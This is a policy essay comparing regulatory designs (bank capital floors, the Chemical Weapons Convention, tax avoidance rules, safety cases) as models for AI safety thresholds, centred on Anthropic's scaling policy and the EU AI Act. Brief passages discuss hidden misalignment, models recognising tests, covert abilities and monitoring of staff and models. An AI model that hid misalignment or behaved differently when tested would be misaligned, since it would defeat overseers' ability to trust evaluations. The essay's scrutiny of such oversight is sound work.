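Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, and the delay it announced that month was voluntary. The policy's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of the alignment of Anthropic's models, and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development work and uses AI to look for threats from staff and models. Anthropic recommends further measures for the whole industry, such as protection against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive, but says it "cannot commit" to them unilaterally. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

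The most checkable consequence is outside review. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a version with almost nothing removed. It must ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors must approve the reviewer.

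However, this duty may not have started yet. The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the automated research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold through its expected pace of progress. But it didn't name a model that had crossed the threshold, and it had just said that Mythos 5.2 had not. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next risk report, due by February 2027, doesn't yet require an outside review.

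Anthropic may well arrange a review anyway, since METR reviewed the February and August reports before the company had declared the threshold met. But it could remove the doubt by making the declaration trigger a review within a fixed number of days, whichever model the declaration concerns.

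## Combining a checkable line with a test of purpose

Deciding whether to make a declaration takes judgement, but the declaration could automatically start an outside review with a checkable deadline. Regulators in other fields have long combined judgement-based and checkable criteria in this way. Their designs differ in which criterion prevails when the two disagree, and in who decides.

### A floor under banks' models

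Basel III's output floor and leverage ratio both set crude minimums for the capital a large bank must hold, whatever its own risk models calculate. Ignoring differences in the kinds of capital that count towards each requirement, the bank needs capital equal to the largest of three amounts: 8% of its assets as risk-weighted by its models, 72.5% of what the standard risk weights would require, and 3% of its total assets.

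The table shows the capital that three invented banks, each with assets of 100, would need. Each bank would have to hold the largest amount in its row.

| Main business | Average weight: models / standard | Models | Output floor | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 80% / 90% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Mortgages | 20% / 60% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Government bonds | 5% / 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

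A supervisor has to approve the bank's models, but nobody has any discretion over the other two amounts. The mortgage bank therefore gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further. The company lender can still cut its requirement by almost a fifth, from 6.4 to 5.2, before it reaches the floor, so a floor limits the reward for gaming a model but doesn't remove it.

A crude backstop does least damage when it rarely determines the requirement. It does determine the bond bank's requirement, which is capital of 3 whatever the bank holds. The bank could therefore replace safe bonds with riskier loans, without needing more capital, until its models gave an average risk weight of 37.5% (3 / 8%).

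### Several ratios together

Regulators can also treat several measures as separate alarms. In a Bank of England staff study, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues used 2006 figures from 76 large banks to test how well such a combination would have identified those that failed in the financial crisis. Their measures included the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's reliable funding over the next year with the funding its assets require.

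Their rule predicted failure if a bank fell below the threshold on any of the three. They then looked for the thresholds that would catch a given share of the failed banks with the fewest false alarms. To catch 85%, they needed these:

| Ratio | Threshold when used alone | Threshold when used with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
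| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Each threshold can be more lenient when the three are combined, because it has to catch only the failures that the other two miss. When the target was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together. For higher targets, the combination gave fewer false alarms. Higher targets matter more when missing a failure is far worse than investigating unnecessarily, as it would be with an AI model that could cause a catastrophe.

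The thresholds come from a single crisis, and the leverage ratio predicted failure less well than the risk-weighted ratio in North America, where regulators already limited leverage. Using both ratios still predicted failure better than using either alone. A regulator that can't predict which measure companies will learn to manipulate has good reason to keep more than one.

Joining criteria with "and" rather than "or" greatly changes which cases they cover. Suppose three independent checks each catch half of the dangerous cases and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If any one check is enough to trigger action, they catch 87.5% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flag 27% of the harmless ones. If all three must flag a case, they catch 12.5% and wrongly flag 0.1%. Real checks overlap, so the differences would be smaller. California's SB 53 and the first American limits on AI chips both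 required two conditions at once, so a company could stay outside either rule by avoiding just one of its conditions.

### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty also lists specific chemicals in three schedules, which determine what members must declare and what international inspectors routinely check.

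Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. A plant must appear in its country's declaration if it handles more than one tonne a year, and becomes open to routine inspection above ten tonnes. These limits are easy to apply, but staying below them doesn't make a weapon legal. Anyone who made half a tonne of thiodiglycol for mustard gas would violate the ban without appearing in a declaration. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, because water companies and factories use so much of it, but using it as a weapon is a clear violation.

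This design worked when attackers used a poison that was not on the treaty's lists. In March 2018 they poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. No Novichok was on the lists, but the treaty already banned the poison because of its purpose. In November 2019 the members added Novichok agents to the strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The treaty's inspectorate found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list, and the ban still applied to it.

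A purpose test also has a weakness, because people can disagree about the purpose. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and it killed more than 120 of the hostages. Members disagreed for 19 years about whether the exception covered such gases. In December 2021 they decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system doesn't count as law enforcement, which turned part of the standard into a rule.

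Enforcement is also much stronger for the lists than for the purpose test. Inspectors visit declared plants routinely. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of an undeclared site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government of hiding a weapon is a serious diplomatic step, and routine inspections don't require it.

An AI developer could write a biological-weapons threshold in the same form. The developer would promise not to release a model that gives serious help to attackers, and name a few tests on which a high score automatically brings in an outside reviewer. A low score would mean only that no review was automatic, so the developer couldn't cite it as proof of keeping the promise. To avoid the treaty's weakness, the developer would need to let the reviewer ask for an examination without first making an accusation.

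### A rule against avoidance

American tax law contains thousands of precise rules, and people can design transactions around them. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had handed them to her, she would have owed income tax on a dividend. Instead she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, then closed it six days after creating it and took the shares. On paper this was a corporate reorganisation, which the tax code treated more generously. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the reorganisation was one in form only.

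Courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction keeps its tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax. An expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the tax saved.

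The tax authority makes the first judgement and a court can overrule it. A taxpayer who loses owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% for a transaction not properly disclosed, and can't escape the penalty by showing good faith. These penalties are weaker than they look. Ignoring interest and legal fees, avoidance pays on average unless the chance of losing exceeds:

1 / (1 + penalty rate)

That is 83% for a penalty of 20% and 71% for one of 40%. Higher penalties would deter more avoidance, but they would also punish people who had misjudged an uncertain test. The test is considerably uncertain because Congress left the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant. The tax authority said in 2010 that it didn't intend to issue general guidance on which kinds of transaction the doctrine covers. A list of safe transactions would have reassured honest taxpayers, but it would also have helped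 others design transactions to avoid the doctrine.

The first part of the test, on real effects, resembles asking whether the harm fell when a firm crossed a line, and it would give the same answers for Repo 105, the conduits and the H20. The part on purpose would be less useful for AI. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs saves money whether or not a compute threshold exists, so it can nearly always give an honest commercial reason for doing so. A rule against avoidance should therefore depend on effect, and apply if the new model keeps the dangerous abilities the threshold was meant to catch. Someone would have to test the model to find out, so the rule would work only for models a regulator already had reason to suspect.

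### A presumption that either side can challenge

The EU AI Act provides in advance for exceptions to its threshold of 10^25 operations by letting a developer try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't well enough supported.

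The developer carries the burden of proof. Its duties stay in force while the Commission considers the challenge, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. Evidence can include benchmark results and forecasts from scaling laws. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as a reason to reclassify the model. Otherwise a developer could escape the duty to assess its safeguards by asserting that they work.

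Below the threshold, the burden moves to the Commission, which can use criteria in an annex to the Act to designate a model as posing systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

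This arrangement can correct errors on both sides of the line, but it corrects those above the line much more easily. A developer whose harmless model is above the line knows about the error and has a strong reason to report it. If a dangerous model is below the line, its developer has no duty to notify anyone and good reasons to keep quiet, so the Commission has to find the model itself. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026. That was three weeks after the office gained the power to enforce these rules.

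The rebuttal test could also let through models that are dangerous in absolute terms. A developer can succeed by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, which the Commission expects to become more capable over time. A model that equalled the leaders of 2025 might fall outside the category in 2027, although it could do as much harm as before. Like a compute threshold that rises with the field, this test suits unfamiliar dangers better than known ones, such as help with making a weapon.

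The number of disputes could also become a problem. If 200 models were above the line by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's forecast, and developers contested half of them, the Commission would have to decide 100 technical disputes. It could save time by rejecting weak arguments quickly, but if it accepted them to clear the backlog, the presumption would become a formality.

Even the checkable part is imprecise. Estimates of compute have to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used slightly more than 10^25. The guidelines limit one way of staying below the line by requiring developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data they later discard. The overview doesn't mention counting the compute used to train the model that generated the data, though that amount is usually much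 larger.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. Unlike all the designs so far, a safety case includes no substantive line. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The author starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that someone can examine. A reviewer can then identify the weakest claim instead of reacting to the whole. Similarly, Australian nursing-home inspection teams had to discuss the evidence on every standard.

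The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this form. It makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the company has considered the right threats, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It supports the claim about misalignment with four arguments, each for the separate conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

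Whether four moderate arguments add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each argument alone cuts them to a third. Four independent arguments would bring the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1%. If all four share the same flaw and count as only one, the odds would be 1 to 3, or 25%. One possible shared flaw, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A numbered structure makes it easier to ask whether the arguments are independent, but a reviewer still has to judge the answer.

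Safety cases fail when nobody scrutinizes them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but its authors had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% "unclassified", and the independent adviser had approved it without checking it properly. An official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

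A reviewer therefore needs enough access to disagree. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. That was enough to test the reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms that October, including employee-like access for a METR team. It also listed independence as a requirement, so evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

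### Fixed procedure around an open judgement

A company can make the procedure around a safety case exact even when it can't do the same for the conclusion. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this:

| Subject | What the policy fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports | One every three to six months, covering the position at most 30 days before publication | How much detail is enough |
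| A riskier model in internal use | A published analysis within 30 days of the company's finding | Whether the model's risks are significantly greater |
| Access inside the company | At least 200 employees see the full text | Which employees |
| Redactions | The company discloses that each one exists | Whether secrecy is justified |
| Outside review, when required | The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board | Whether the redactions are serious enough to require a review |
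| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it | Whether the benefits justify the risks |

The procedural promises are useful because people can catch the company breaking them. Anyone can see if seven months pass without a report, and if only 50 employees receive the full text, some of the others will probably notice. Having two hundred informed readers also makes it harder for the company to publish a conclusion that the private evidence contradicts, and the policy gives staff a way to report violations anonymously.

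But some exact deadlines start only after a decision based on a vague standard. Anthropic has 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model, counted from when it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. If it never determines this, the 30 days never start. The regular report needn't cover the model either, unless Anthropic is using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A deadline that ran from the first internal use of any new model would be much harder to postpone.

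The Responsible Scaling Officer also holds several roles that a stricter design would separate: interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and, with the chief executive, deciding whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust that elects some of its members must also approve the report, but only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. This is a sensible check on a convenient argument, but it applies only if someone first decides that the argument played a major role.

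About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a report appeared on time and reached 200 employees, and find the company fully compliant even if the report's conclusion was wrong.

Regular reporting can reveal lapses in safeguards, as it did in 2026. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Its policy requires it to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described, so the procedure worked as intended. However,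 a purely procedural review could have passed the February report, and outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic found and disclosed it. Williams and Freund note more generally that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would separate the two kinds of audit. Compliance examiners would check whether a developer follows its own framework, and the government could eventually share that work with accredited private firms. Adequacy examiners would decide whether the framework meets federal minimum standards, a judgement the government would never delegate. This split seems right, because more exact wording makes compliance easier to check but doesn't make it easier to judge whether the requirements are sufficient. If the developer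 and the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the company's own executives settle such a dispute, and work can continue in the meantime.

### Principles first and rules later

Regulators can also combine the two kinds of criterion over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers apply them, while governments urgently built up expertise. Requirements would probably become more specific as people learned what worked. A few could be rules from the start, since the right level of detail varies between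 requirements.

The argument depends on seven assumptions, which the chapter states openly:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are in the best position to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives don't match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
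- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules. The first two assumptions still look right, given how often Anthropic has had to redefine its threshold for automated research. The last is plausible for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging than at drafting. A regulator with few experts and little access will struggle both to write a good test for biological risk and to judge whether a company's 100-page argument about that risk is sound. Even a weak regulator can enforce a rule with a date or a number, but applying principles takes a capable one from the first day. If a government adopts the principles but delays hiring experts, companies will in practice regulate themselves.

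Another objection is that the rules may never be written. Companies that benefit from flexibility will resist them, and a legislature that has already passed an AI safety law may consider the subject closed. Montana's legislature replaced its vague daytime speed law with a numerical limit only after a court struck down the 43-year-old law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists 22 years after the treaty took effect, and only after a poisoning. An embarrassing failure prompted the rule in both cases, and waiting for one is tolerable with speeding but not with engineered pandemics.

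Anthropic says it hopes its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time", but since 2023 it has mostly replaced its own policy's specific requirements for future safeguards with general ones. Governments can also act on a principle without ever explaining it. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. Developers can't learn from such decisions what to do differently, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is applying any principle.

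One remedy is to set a timetable for moving to rules. Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' best practices, independent research and the examiners' findings. The technical requirements could change as methods improved, but safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle. This would prevent standards from being quietly weakened, but only if someone can compare margins from one cycle to the next. Anthropic couldn't reliably measure its own sixfold buffer, so a regulator might preserve a meaningless number or approve a weaker requirement that looked equivalent.

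The same proposal includes an open-ended power for dangers that appear between cycles. Senior officials could order a developer to halt work or withdraw a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The 72-hour limit gives companies some protection against misuse of the power, but the standard of evidence could make the power hard to use against a model that nobody has yet been able to test.

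A timetable would be stronger if missing it had a consequence. For example, a law could require developers to meet only a broad principle for the first three years. After that, a strict default, such as mandatory outside approval before each release, would apply to any risk for which the regulator hadn't issued a specific standard. Developers would then have a reason to help write workable standards before the deadline.
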